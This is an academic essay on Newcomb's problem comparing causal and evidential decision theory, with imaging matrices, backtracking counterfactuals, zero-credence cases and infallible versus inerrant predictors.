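An agent doesn't know which world is actual, so she has to apply these judgements to every world she takes seriously. Imaging does this by moving each world's probability to the world or worlds that would result if she did the act. Gallow writes would_A(w)(w\*) for the probability, at world w, that doing A would result in world w\*. If there are finitely many worlds, these probabilities form a matrix.

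Newcomb's problem needs four worlds. Call them M1 and M2 if the million is there, and E1 and E2 if the box is empty, where the number is how many boxes the agent takes. For one-boxing, the matrix is

| From | To M1 | To M2 | To E1 | To E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

and for two-boxing it is

| From | To M1 | To M2 | To E1 | To E2 |
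|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of each row moves to a world with the same box contents. The undecided agent's credences in M1, M2, E1 and E2 are 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495. When she supposes that she one-boxes, the 0.005 on M2 moves to M1 and the 0.495 on E2 moves to E1. Her new credences are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.

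Conditioning on one-boxing would instead put M1 at 0.99 and E1 at 0.01. Most of the weight that imaging gives to the prediction-contradicting world E1 comes from E2, where the prediction is right. (E1 would receive that weight even if the agent had started with no credence in it.)

An act's score is the product of the agent's credences, the matrix for the act and the values of the worlds. Gallow prefers to multiply the matrix by the values first, because this gives what the act would yield in each world. One-boxing would yield 1,000,000 in M1 and M2 and nothing in E1 and E2. Two-boxing would yield 1,001,000 in M1 and M2 and 1,000 in E1 and E2. The matrix form of the dominance argument is that two-boxing yields 1,000 more in every world, so it scores higher whatever credences the agent starts with.

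### Dependency hypotheses and chance

In these matrices, each world sends all its probability to one other world, because the contents of the box determine what each act would pay. Often, though, nothing determines what an act would pay. Gallow imagines that you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If you took the bet, you would lose either $99 or $100. But perhaps it is not true that you would lose $99, and not true that you would lose $100, since nothing determines how the coin would land. If so, both counterfactuals have a credence of zero. Gibbard and Harper's formula then scores the bet at 0, the same as refusing it, and so permits you to take a bet that loses about $100.

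You can avoid this by holding that there is always a fact about how the coin would land, even if nobody could find out what it is. Each counterfactual then gets a credence of 0.5 and the bet scores −99.50. Lewis didn't believe in such facts. In 1981 he proposed a formula that doesn't need them:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K)

K ranges over dependency hypotheses, and V(A & K) is the value the agent expects given that she does A and K is true. Lewis tentatively identified each hypothesis with a set of counterfactuals, one for each act, about what the objective chances of the outcomes would be if she did that act. An objective chance is a probability that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a fair coin's one-half chance of heads. You can be certain that the chance of heads would be 0.5 if you took the bet, so the score is −99.50, which is correct.

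In Newcomb's problem, the oracle has already made its prediction when the agent chooses, so the chance that the million is in the box is either 1 or 0. The 99% is her credence that the oracle is right, not a chance that remains when she chooses. Each act therefore has a certain payoff under each of the two dependency hypotheses, that the million is in the box and that it isn't. Her credence in each hypothesis is 0.5, so the scores are again 500,000 and 501,000.

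This works only if the hypotheses are detailed enough. If the agent's only hypothesis were that the contents don't depend on her act, without specifying what they are, then V(A & K) would be an ordinary conditional expectation. One-boxing would score 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, as under EDT.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* shows how close Lewis's formula is to imaging. It can be written as a rule for supposing an act, in which the agent conditions on the act within each hypothesis and then averages:

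Cr_A(X) = Σ Cr(K) × Cr(X | A & K)

With the two detailed hypotheses, this rule turns the agent's credences of 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495 into 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 for one-boxing, just as the matrix does. Gallow also expresses Lewis's theory as a matrix. Its entry for w and w\* is the chance of w\* given the act, as assessed at w at the time of choice. This works as long as the act has some chance of happening.

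### When the versions agree

Skyrms used the same formula as Lewis but wanted to avoid counterfactuals because they are ambiguous. Each of his hypotheses fully specifies the causally relevant factors that the agent can't influence. Howard Sobel and James Joyce used imaging and allowed a world's probability to be divided among several other worlds.

| Version | Score of act A | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
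| Gibbard and Harper | Σ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O) | One particular outcome would result from each act |
| Lewis | Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K), with K about chances | Each outcome would have a definite chance if the act were done |
| Skyrms | Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K), with K about factors outside the agent's influence | Those factors, together with the act, settle the chances |
| Sobel and Joyce | Σ Cr_A(w) × V(w), with Cr_A given by imaging | There is a suitable way to divide each world's probability |

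Armendt calls these four versions very much alike in spirit but thinks their differences are philosophically significant. Gallow proves that they give the same scores under certain conditions. Each act must have one outcome that would certainly result, each outcome must settle everything the agent cares about, and she must have no information from the future that bypasses the chances. The counterfactuals must also hold the same things fixed. Newcomb's problem as usually told meets these conditions, so the choice between versions doesn't affect the case for taking both boxes.

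Gibbard and Harper's theory differs from the others on ordinary gambles, such as the coin bet. Joyce gives an example where even the chances are indefinite. If you had one more child than you will ever actually have, he thinks, there would be no definite chance of her becoming a dentist. He therefore lets the agent's credence under a supposition fall anywhere within the limits set by whatever chances are definite. Lewis had seen that indefinite chances might become a problem and wrote, "let us cross that bridge if we come to it".

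The versions also differ when the agent has news from the future. In the earlier example of a $50 bet on heads, a seer has said that the fair coin will land tails. Lewis's formula uses the agent's credence given her act and a hypothesis, and that credence already reflects the news, so betting scores −50. Imaging by the coin's ordinary chance divides each world's probability equally between heads and tails, so betting scores +25. *Letters from Long Ago* describes a way to change this with "centered" chances, which depend partly on what happens after the choice. In a world where the agent bets and the coin lands tails, the centered chance of tails is 1, so the world keeps all its probability. An agent who is certain that she will bet then scores betting at −50.

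Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, presents another case where the theories of Lewis and Sobel diverge. Listwa takes it to show that Lewis's agent still treats her act partly as evidence, because she conditions on it within each hypothesis, and that a properly causal theory needs imaging. This criticism seems fair if the hypotheses leave open something the act is evidence about. Otherwise, conditioning on the act would do no harm.

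The name "causal decision theory" has led to a dispute. Brian Hedden (2023) argues that counterfactual decision theory is different from causal decision theory and better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock away and break the window instead. Suppose the broken window is worth 10 to you and throwing subtracts 1. Throwing would cause the window to break, but it would break anyway, so throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 10. A theory that counted everything an act causes toward its value would get this wrong. Gallow replies that the theories proposed by the founders of causal decision theory concern what you influence, and you have no influence over whether the window breaks. Their formulas give 9 for throwing and 10 for doing nothing, as Hedden wants.

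### The backtracking reading

All these versions require the counterfactuals to keep the past fixed, but people don't always use them that way. In Lewis's example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks either conclusion can be right in a suitable context. Ordinarily we keep the past fixed, but an argument like the one about Jim's pride can lead us to backtrack for a while. The phrase "would have to have been" is often a sign of this.

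In 1981 Terry Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem is a context that calls for backtracking. In judging which possible world is closest, he gives the predictor's accuracy priority over a perfect match with the actual past, so the closest world where the agent takes both boxes is one where the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. He argues on practical grounds that because the agent is virtually certain the predictor has correctly foreseen her choice, she should treat worlds where it errs as irrelevant to her decision. Horgan thinks that those who keep the past fixed have no comparable argument and can only repeat that the million is already there or not. Craig (1987) explains Horgan's argument in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* and sides with one-boxers.

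Horgan's reading changes the matrices. When the agent supposes that she one-boxes, E2 now sends its probability to M1 instead of E1. When she supposes that she two-boxes, M1 sends its probability to E2 instead of M2. The worlds where the oracle has already made a mistake still keep their own probability if she does the same act there, because every world is closest to itself. For the undecided agent,

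- one-boxing: 0.995 × 1,000,000 + 0.005 × 0 = 995,000
- two-boxing: 0.995 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,001,000 = 6,000

These are close to EDT's scores of 990,000 and 11,000, although she has used imaging throughout.

I don't think Horgan's practical argument succeeds. The agent is nearly certain that the prediction matches the act she will actually perform, and she can believe this while keeping the past fixed. If she is going to take both boxes, every world where she takes one box is non-actual, including those where the oracle foresaw it. So she can't exclude a world from the comparison just because she is confident it isn't actual. Horgan could reply that she should evaluate each act as if it were the one she was going to perform, but that is the evidential method, which a causal decision theorist already rejects.

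Horgan's argument would also apply to the smoking lesion if the gene and smoking went together 99% of the time. The agent would then be nearly certain that she won't smoke without having the gene. By Horgan's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility of smoking without the gene, and so she should not smoke. His defender must either accept this or find a relevant difference between a gene and a prediction.

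*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2021) gives an example that makes backtracking look dangerous as a guide to action. You are on a roof with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live. Neither of us seems to have said anything false, but your answer is no reason to jump. A one-boxer can reply that you can see there is no net, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into the opaque box. That difference is real, but it concerns what the agent knows, and her act has no more influence on what is in the box than yours has on whether there is a net.

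After finding the million, a one-boxer who backtracks must also make the odd claim that she would not have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes, even though they contained that much when she chose. Craig cites Dennis Ahern's discussion of such a case and accepts the claim where the predictor is God, who knows what the agent will do.

John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer can also reply by granting the backtracking counterfactuals and keeping the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that Fischer's argument fails. It is hard to see how the agent could use the counterfactual that the box would have been empty to guide her choice while also comparing her acts with the box's contents held fixed.

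The simplest reply is to stipulate that the conditional doesn't backtrack. *Two-boxing is irrational* observes that English often allows backtracking. Someone who insists on eight hours' sleep can truly say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. But the paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can define their conditional as they like. English usage can then neither refute nor support CDT. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* argues that anyone attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals. Stipulation avoids that choice, but only by building into the conditional the principle that the agent should hold fixed whatever she doesn't influence. A one-boxer who rejects that principle has no reason to use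 the stipulated conditional when she decides.

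## Whether a counterfactual that contradicts the prediction must have a chance of happening

A counterfactual that keeps the past fixed makes the agent consider cases in which the prediction is wrong. When the oracle errs 1% of the time, such cases do occasionally occur. When the predictor is infallible, the agent is certain that none will, and it is natural to think that a case with no chance of happening shouldn't count towards a decision. CDT gives such cases weight anyway. It can do this consistently, because the agent only has to be able to suppose the case coherently. She doesn't have to think it might happen. (Whether her certainty should still change her choice is a further matter.)

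### A credence of zero and a weight of 0.3

Suppose the agent has credence 0.3 that she will take one box and is certain that the prediction is right. Her credence that the prediction was one-boxing is then also 0.3. The table shows what happens to the four possible cases when she conditions on two-boxing and when she supposes each act.

| Act | Prediction | Credence | Given two-boxing | After do(two-box) | After do(one-box) |
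|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-boxing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Two-box | One-boxing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-boxing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two-box | Two-boxing | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The scores under CDT are

- do(two-box): 0.3 × 1,001,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 301,000
- do(one-box): 0.3 × 1,000,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300,000

Almost all of the 301,000 comes from the case in which she takes both boxes after a prediction of one-boxing. Her credence in that case is zero, but its weight is 0.3 when she supposes that she takes both boxes, because she keeps her opinion about the prediction and changes only the act. The weight comes from the first row of the table, where the predictor correctly predicts one-boxing.

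The two numbers are probabilities of different things. Zero is her probability that she will take both boxes after a prediction that she would take one. The 0.3 is her probability that the million would be there if she took both boxes, holding fixed what she now thinks about the prediction.

Fusco gives an everyday example of how such answers can differ. If you learn that your watch is a Rolex and not a Timex, you have good evidence that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes. If you instead suppose that you buy a Rolex, you should think you would be poorer, because they cost a lot.

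The supposed case also doesn't need any credence. You are certain that you won't drink the bleach under your sink, so you have zero credence in drinking it and falling ill. You are still nearly certain that you would fall ill if you drank it, and this is an excellent reason not to. But this example doesn't show that 0.3 is the right number in Newcomb's problem, because with zero credence in drinking the bleach, your ordinary conditional credence doesn't supply a rival figure. The agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it 70% likely that she will take both boxes, and her conditional credence in the million given that act is exactly zero. Evidential decision theorists think she should use that figure.

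The 0.3 that CDT uses is her probability that the million is there, and she can hold it while being certain that the predictor is right. She would pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the million is there, since she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will take one box. But she would pay nothing for a ticket worth $100 if the prediction is wrong, or for one worth $100 if she takes both boxes and finds the million.

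Fusco states the predictor's accuracy as a conditional credence for each act, so an agent who comes to lean more towards one act also has no reason to trust the predictor less. Her credence that the prediction is wrong stays at zero whichever act she leans towards.

The agent does have to suppose that the predictor errs. When she supposes two-boxing, she gives a weight of 0.3 to possibilities in which it has made a mistake, and when she supposes one-boxing, she gives them 0.7. Critics are right that the calculation includes failures of an infallible predictor, but this does not mean that the agent has started to doubt its infallibility.

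### Three reasons why a case cannot happen

People may say a case that contradicts the prediction "can't happen" because the agent gives it no credence, because the past and the laws of nature exclude it, or because its description contradicts itself. Only the last of these reasons prevents every theory from giving the case weight.

Zero credence is a fact about the agent's state of mind. She may have watched the predictor succeed a thousand times and no longer have any doubt, but she could still be mistaken. Her certainty would not stop someone from taking both boxes after a prediction of one-boxing.

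The past and the laws of nature can rule out an act without making it logically impossible. Suppose the predictor recorded the exact state of the agent and her surroundings yesterday, and used deterministic laws to calculate that she would take one box. Any world in which she takes both must then have a different past or break one of those laws, but both kinds of world are logically possible. Lewis's small miracles, for example, happen in worlds that share our past but break our laws.

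An agent can give credence to a case that the laws exclude, because she may not know the laws or the relevant facts about the past. Fusco distinguishes being unsure whether a deterministic theory is true from being unsure what it predicts. An agent could be very confident that the theory is true and still have no idea whether it predicts that she will raise her hand, because working that out would take impossibly detailed knowledge of the initial conditions.

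You can't always stay confident in a law under a supposition, either. Fusco gives the example of raising your hand faster than the speed of light. However confident you are in a theory that forbids this, you can't keep the theory when you suppose that you do it.

A contradiction, by contrast, must have probability zero, because supposing an act must produce credences that obey the laws of probability. For example, no world contains an agent who takes both boxes after a correct prediction that she would take only one. But the description is consistent if it leaves out that the prediction was correct. "She takes both boxes, and the prediction was one-boxing" just describes a mistaken prediction.

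If the past and the laws rule out an event, then supposing that it happens contradicts any description of the case that includes the relevant past and laws. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis considers a history and a principle that gives a certain future a chance of exactly one after that history. He denies that the history and the principle could both hold without that future following. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* uses a similar point to argue against CDT: there is no world where a deterministic theory holds, the past and the theory together entail that the agent does an act, and the agent doesn't do it. The paper specifies that the laws have no exceptions, because someone might otherwise reply that a law can hold despite an occasional violation.

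| Why the case can't happen | What remains possible | Can it have weight under a supposition? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives it no credence | The case itself, if she is mistaken | Yes |
| The past and the laws exclude it | The same act with a different past or different laws | Yes, if the supposition may give up a law |
| Its description is contradictory | A similar case with part of the description removed | No |

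The word "infallible" can hide these differences. It may mean only that the agent is certain the predictor is right, whichever act she does, and so has zero credence in its being wrong. It may also mean the much stronger claim that the predictor is right in every possible world. In that case, no possible world contains a wrong prediction, so CDT has no world to which it can assign the 0.3.

### What the formulas require

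Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes Newcomb's problem as a set of equations, one for each variable. With the usual sums of money, the payoff equation is

U = 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

Here A is the act and Y is the prediction, with 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. To suppose an act, you delete the equation that determines A and put the chosen value into the other equations. The payoff equation covers all four combinations of act and prediction, including any that never occur. For example, it gives 1,001,000 when A = 1 and Y = 0.

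Sjölander treats agents as members of a population, which makes the 0.3 easier to understand. Suppose a predictor is right about all ten people in a population. Three take one box and get $1,000,000 each, and seven take both and get $1,000 each. If we set A to 1 for everyone and leave the predictions unchanged, the three former one-boxers get $1,001,000 each and the other seven still get $1,000 each, so the average is $301,000. If we set A to 0 for everyone, the three get $1,000,000 each and the seven get nothing, so the average is $300,000.

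In this calculation you average over all ten people. But to find the average payoff given an act, you divide by the share of people who do that act, which is zero if nobody does it. This can easily happen, because Sjölander proves that if everyone followed CDT and had correct beliefs about the population, they would all choose the same act. In Newcomb's problem they would all take both boxes, so the average payoff among one-boxers would not exist. You could still calculate what people would get if you set them all to one-box.

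Imaging doesn't require the agent to have any prior credence in the case either. In the example, the 0.3 moves from the world where she takes one box and the million is there to the world where she takes both and the million is there. The second world only has to exist and be the right one to receive the probability. *Letters from Long Ago* describes Sobel's version, in which the chance of an outcome if an act were done can be defined even in a world where nobody does the act, but it must be defined in every world to which the agent gives some credence.

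By contrast, Lewis's formula, Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K), gives neither act a score if V is calculated in the usual way. To score two-boxing, the agent needs V(two-box & million), the value she expects given that she takes both boxes and the million is there. Calculating it requires dividing by her credence in that combination, which is zero, so she gets no value even though the two boxes would clearly contain $1,001,000. One-boxing has the same problem, because her credence in taking one box when it is empty is also zero.

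A description of CDT in *Causal decision theory and determinism* (Pruss 2010) faces the same difficulty. In it, Fred cares only about your interests and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. On this description, the best choice is the one Fred would be most pleased to hear about. Fred works out how good each act would be by conditioning on the act and everything he knows. But if he knows what the prediction was and that the predictor is certain to be right, he can deduce your choice. To evaluate the other act, he would have to condition on something he knows is false.

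Using unconditional credences in the states avoids the problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in the state that produces it. For CDT, the states must be causally independent of the acts. The agent has a credence of 0.3 that the million is there and 0.7 that the box is empty, and multiplies these by the payoffs in the ordinary decision table, which has an entry for every act in every state.

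| Method | Score of two-boxing in the 0.3 example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff equation | 301,000 | A payoff for each combination of act and prediction |
| Imaging | 301,000 | A world where she takes both boxes and the million is there |
| Unconditional credences in states | 301,000 | An outcome for each act in each state |
| Lewis's formula | Undefined | Some credence in taking both boxes with the million there |
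| EDT | 1,000 | Some credence in taking both boxes |

EDT has a similar gap, since the ordinary ratio definition of conditional credence can't be used to score an act that the agent is certain she won't do. Fusco mentions ways to extend conditional credence to conditions with a credence of zero. If we allow the agent to be certain that she gets $1,001,000 given that she two-boxes and the million is there, Lewis's formula also gives 301,000.

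Statisticians call the same difficulty a failure of positivity. To estimate a treatment's effect from records of what people chose, they often divide people into groups by the causes of that choice, compare treated and untreated people within each group, and average the results. This works only if people in every group have some chance of being treated and some chance of not, which is the positivity condition. If doctors never give a certain drug to patients with kidney disease, no number of records will let you compare kidney patients who took the drug with kidney patients who didn't.

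The drug would still have some effect on those patients. Positivity is needed only to estimate that effect from the records. Someone who understood how the drug works might be able to predict the effect, though this would be riskier than a prediction based on treated patients.

With an infallible predictor, positivity fails in every group, because every player does what was predicted. No record of past games could therefore directly show what a two-boxer gets when the million is there. The agent has to infer this from how the game works, which is much simpler than how a drug works. The host has put money in the boxes, and the player keeps what is in the boxes she takes. A one-boxer could object that a game with guaranteed correct predictions might not work so simply, and that the million might, for instance, vanish if she reached for the second box. But then her act would affect the contents,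 and the ordinary decision table would be wrong.

### Lewis on certainty

Lewis avoided the undefined cases by denying that a reasonable agent would have zero credence in them. *Letters from Long Ago* explains that his formula requires nonzero credence in every combination of an available act and a dependency hypothesis the agent takes seriously. It quotes his 1981 defence of this requirement, which objects that absolute certainty amounts to a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what". Fusco reads the passage as apparently denying, on these grounds, that an agent could face a Newcomb problem while completely certain about the predictor.

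In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis writes that every genuine possibility deserves some credence, "perhaps infinitesimal but not zero". An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Allowing infinitesimal credences helps answer the worry that there may be too many possibilities for each to get an ordinary positive credence.

Lewis has a good point about real predictors. A thousand correct predictions are strong evidence that the next one will be correct, but they don't justify betting your life against a penny on it. A reasonable person would allow for an undetected fault, a lucky streak or a trick by the host. Someone who says the predictor is certain to be right usually means only that the remaining doubt is too small to mention.

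It is easy to see what happens if the agent follows Lewis's advice. Suppose she moves a small credence e to each case in which the prediction is wrong, while keeping her credence in the million at 0.3:

- one-box with the million: 0.3 − e
- two-box with the million: e
- one-box with an empty box: e
- two-box with an empty box: 0.7 − e

Two-boxing when the million is there is worth 1,001,000, so Lewis's formula gives 0.3 × 1,001,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 301,000. The result is the same whether e is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, but it is undefined if e is zero.

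The small credence therefore prevents a division by zero but does not affect the score. If the 301,000 depended on a real risk that the predictor would fail, it should change with that risk. Lewis's requirement looks like a condition for using his formula rather than a reason why cases that contradict the prediction matter. A causal decision theorist who uses imaging or a payoff equation does not need this requirement.

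The requirement also fits awkwardly with Lewis's view, as reported in *Letters from Long Ago*, that decision theory should be able to advise agents on the basis of their own beliefs and desires, even irrational ones. The paper uses this view to argue that he couldn't dismiss agents with unfounded premonitions. The same argument applies to an agent who is unreasonably certain about a predictor. Even if she shouldn't have become certain, she still has to choose, and a theory that gives neither act a score can't advise her.

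Lewis's principle also doesn't apply to contradictions, because it covers only genuine possibilities. In a deterministic world, a dependency hypothesis that included the whole past and all the laws would be inconsistent with some acts, and open-mindedness would not justify giving any credence to the combination of such an act and that hypothesis. In a postscript in the same volume, Lewis says he had presupposed that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis. He therefore needs hypotheses that leave out some of the facts that determine the act.

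Wlodek Rabinowicz had argued that this compatibility conflicts with other assumptions Lewis seemed to make. For example, suppose that if you bet on a fair coin, it would have an equal chance of landing heads or tails. If betting is compatible with this hypothesis, both are true in some world, where the coin lands, say, heads. On one common assumption, supposing that you bet should leave all of that world's probability where it is, because you already bet there. But under the hypothesis, half of it should move to worlds where the coin lands tails. Lewis replied that this was a misunderstanding, since he didn't accept that a world must keep all its probability when the agent supposes an act that she already does in it.

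### Deleting the impossible cells

People who debate Newcomb's problem online often argue that the standard decision table is misleading if the predictor is infallible. They say two of its cells, taking both boxes when the million is there and taking one box when it isn't, contradict the stipulation that the prediction is correct. Including these cells replaces the infallible predictor with a fallible one. Without them, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The dominance argument then fails, because it compares both acts in the same state, and each state now allows only one.

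Fourny (2017) develops a related idea for games with several players in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*. Game theorists usually check whether a player could do better by changing her own strategy while everyone else's stays the same. Fourny instead assumes that the players predict each other correctly in all possible worlds, so if one of them chose differently, the others would have anticipated it.

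Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Fourny's method repeatedly removes outcomes in which a player gets less than she can guarantee herself:

1. Each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so the two outcomes in which somebody gets 0 go.
2. In what remains, cooperating guarantees 2, so mutual defection goes too.
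3. Only mutual cooperation is left.

For symmetric games, the result agrees with Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, according to which players who reason identically should expect to reach the same answer. Fourny adds that players can use the argument as long as they believe in this perfect mutual prediction, even if the belief is false.

If the prediction is correct in every logically possible world, it is right to delete the cells where the act contradicts the prediction. No world then exists in which the agent takes both boxes after a prediction of one-boxing, and a supposition can't give weight to a world that doesn't exist. But the usual story doesn't establish that the prediction is correct in every logically possible world. In that story, the agent learns that the prediction will match whatever she does and that nothing she does now can influence it. She can accept both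 claims and still think that the prediction would have been wrong if she had acted differently.

Fourny assumes that the prediction counterfactually depends on the decision, not just that the two match. If this dependence is a kind of influence, a causal decision theorist can include it in the calculation and take one box. If it isn't, she will want to know why it should guide her choice. To delete the cells is to assume one answer without arguing for it.

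The agent's certainty alone does not justify deleting the two cells, even though she gives each of them zero credence. Scoring each act by the credences that remain is simply EDT. A general rule of ignoring everything with zero credence would also delete too much. If the agent becomes certain that she will take both boxes, her credence in taking one box and finding the million is also zero, so the rule would delete that cell and leave her with nothing to compare two-boxing with. The same rule would stop you from considering what would happen if you drank the bleach, if you were certain that you wouldn't drink it.

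An appeal to the past and the laws of nature faces a similar problem. Suppose the world is deterministic and the prediction was two-boxing. If the agent took only the opaque box and found it empty, the prediction would have been wrong. If the agent took only that box and found the million, yesterday's prediction would have been different. Neither case can happen, because in a deterministic world any act the agent doesn't do conflicts with the past or the laws, so the impossibility of one case doesn't settle which to use. The person who deletes cells keeps the prediction accurate and lets the past vary, while the causal decision theorist keeps the past fixed and lets the prediction's accuracy vary.

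Some people draw a stronger conclusion from determinism. They argue that the agent has no options by the time she chooses, so decision theory should apply only to an earlier moment, when her character was not yet fixed. This argument would undermine the one-boxer's deliberation as much as the two-boxer's. It also doesn't help an agent who is standing in front of the boxes and doesn't yet know what she will do.

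Deleting cells, like Horgan's backtracking, would lead the agent in the smoking lesion to abstain if the gene and smoking always went together. Some defenders of deletion accept this, and a few add that under a perfect correlation smoking might as well cause the gene. But an effect doesn't have to cause its cause, even when the two always occur together. If a barometer has never been wrong, its needle has never pointed to "fair" during a storm, but pushing the needle to "fair" still wouldn't end a storm.

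A defender can reply that pushing the needle makes the barometer unreliable, whereas the predictor is supposed to be right however the agent chooses. This difference is real and explains why the barometer case seems easier. But the predictor's reliability only guarantees that the prediction matches what she will do. To delete the cells, she also needs a guarantee about what the prediction would have been if she had chosen otherwise.

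Dividing the possibilities by whether the predictor is right also makes the deletion look natural. The agent is certain that the predictor is right, and in that state one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. This works as an evidential calculation, because learning what she does wouldn't change her confidence in the predictor. But CDT requires states that are causally independent of the acts, and these are not, because once the prediction has been made, her act determines whether it is correct.

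The agent has already used the predictor's accuracy to form her opinion about the contents of the box, so the complaint that the full table leaves it out is only partly right. Under CDT, she only has to avoid also assuming that the prediction matches her act when she supposes a different act. A one-boxer can fairly criticise this, but the disagreement is about how to use the accuracy.

Assuming that a predictor is right in every possible world also strictly limits who can play the game. Fourny notes that people who hear a prediction about themselves can act to make it false, so a perfect predictor has to find one that stays true after they hear it, and sometimes none exists. Suppose both boxes are transparent and a player has firmly decided to take both if she sees the million and only one if she doesn't. If the prediction is one-boxing, she sees the million and takes both boxes. If it is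 two-boxing, she sees an empty box and takes only that one. Every prediction about her is wrong, so deleting the cells with wrong predictions would delete the whole table. This doesn't happen when the box is opaque, but it shows that you can't make a predictor necessarily right just by stipulating it. You also have to assume that players like her can't exist, or that something would stop them from carrying out their plan.

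## Whether an infallible predictor should change the choice

Many people would take both boxes if the predictor were usually right, but only one if it were never wrong. Neither CDT nor EDT supports switching at the point where the predictor becomes infallible. We can see this by comparing the scores, as the predictor improves, for the agent who has credence 0.3 that she will take one box.

| Accuracy | CDT, one box | CDT, both boxes | EDT, one box | EDT, both boxes |
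|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 460,000 | 461,000 | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 99% | 304,000 | 305,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 99.99% | 300,040 | 301,040 | 999,900 | 1,100 |
| 100% | 300,000 | 301,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes is $1,000 ahead in every row under CDT, and taking one box is ahead in every row under EDT. The last two rows are nearly identical, so anyone who chooses differently in them needs a reason that comes from outside both calculations.

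### What Nozick said about certainty

Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but he thought the predictor's accuracy affected how people react. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time (quoted in Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave. Many of the people who wrote letters to *Scientific American* were willing to take one box at any accuracy above 50.05%, which supports Neal.

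In his 1969 essay, Nozick left open what to choose in the limiting case, where the agent is certain that the prediction is right, though some accounts credit him with recommending one box. He wrote that the natural argument in that case is for one box, because you know that you will get $1,000 if you take both and a million if you take one. But he then asked whether two-boxers, himself included, really wanted to take one box from a predictor who never errs and both from one who errs once in 20 billion cases. He also asked how certainty could remove the force of the dominance argument, and he answered neither question.

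### Right in fact, and right whatever you do

Suppose a friend who knows your habits predicted your lunch order this morning and wrote "soup" on a card. You order soup. Your friend may have been right every day for years, but if you had ordered a sandwich today, the card would still have read "soup". A waiter who writes down your order as you give it, however, would have been right whatever you ordered, because your order determines what the waiter writes.

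The agent's certainty about the oracle may be like your certainty about your friend's card, which doesn't determine what the prediction would have been if she had acted differently. If she thinks the prediction would have been the same, she should take both boxes under CDT.

If the player's act influences the prediction or the contents of the box, CDT and EDT both favour one-boxing. For example, a hidden trapdoor might drop the million out of the opaque box whenever she reaches for the other one. Setting her act to one-boxing then yields $1,000,000, and setting it to two-boxing yields $1,000.

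In an intermediate case, the prediction might have been different because a different act would have had different causes, such as a different character for the oracle to examine. This is Horgan's backtracking reading, and causal decision theorists don't count this kind of dependence as influence. Craig links his defence of one-boxing to the view that God's foreknowledge depends counterfactually on what people will freely do. A causal decision theorist would want to know whether that dependence is more like the waiter's note or backtracking.

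| What the agent believes about the prediction | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| It is right, but it would have been wrong if she had acted differently | Both boxes | One box |
| It would be right whatever she did, because her act influences it or the contents of the box | One box | One box |
| It would be right whatever she did, because a different act would have had different causes | Both boxes | One box |
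| It is right in every possible world | No score for an act that contradicts it, if the past stays fixed | One box |

Fischer (2001), in *Critical Notice*, defends changing the choice between the first of these cases and the last. He calls a predictor "inerrant" if it is always right but could have been wrong, and "infallible" if it is right in every possible world. He starts from the premise that an agent can do only what would extend the actual past.

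An inerrant predictor is never wrong but could be, so an agent could take one box or both, given the past, whichever prediction was made. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each case, so she should take both. If the predictor is infallible, meaning right in every possible world, she can only do what was predicted, and the dominance argument has no second possible act to compare. Since she doesn't know which act is open to her, Fischer thinks she should ask which would leave her better off, and choose one box.

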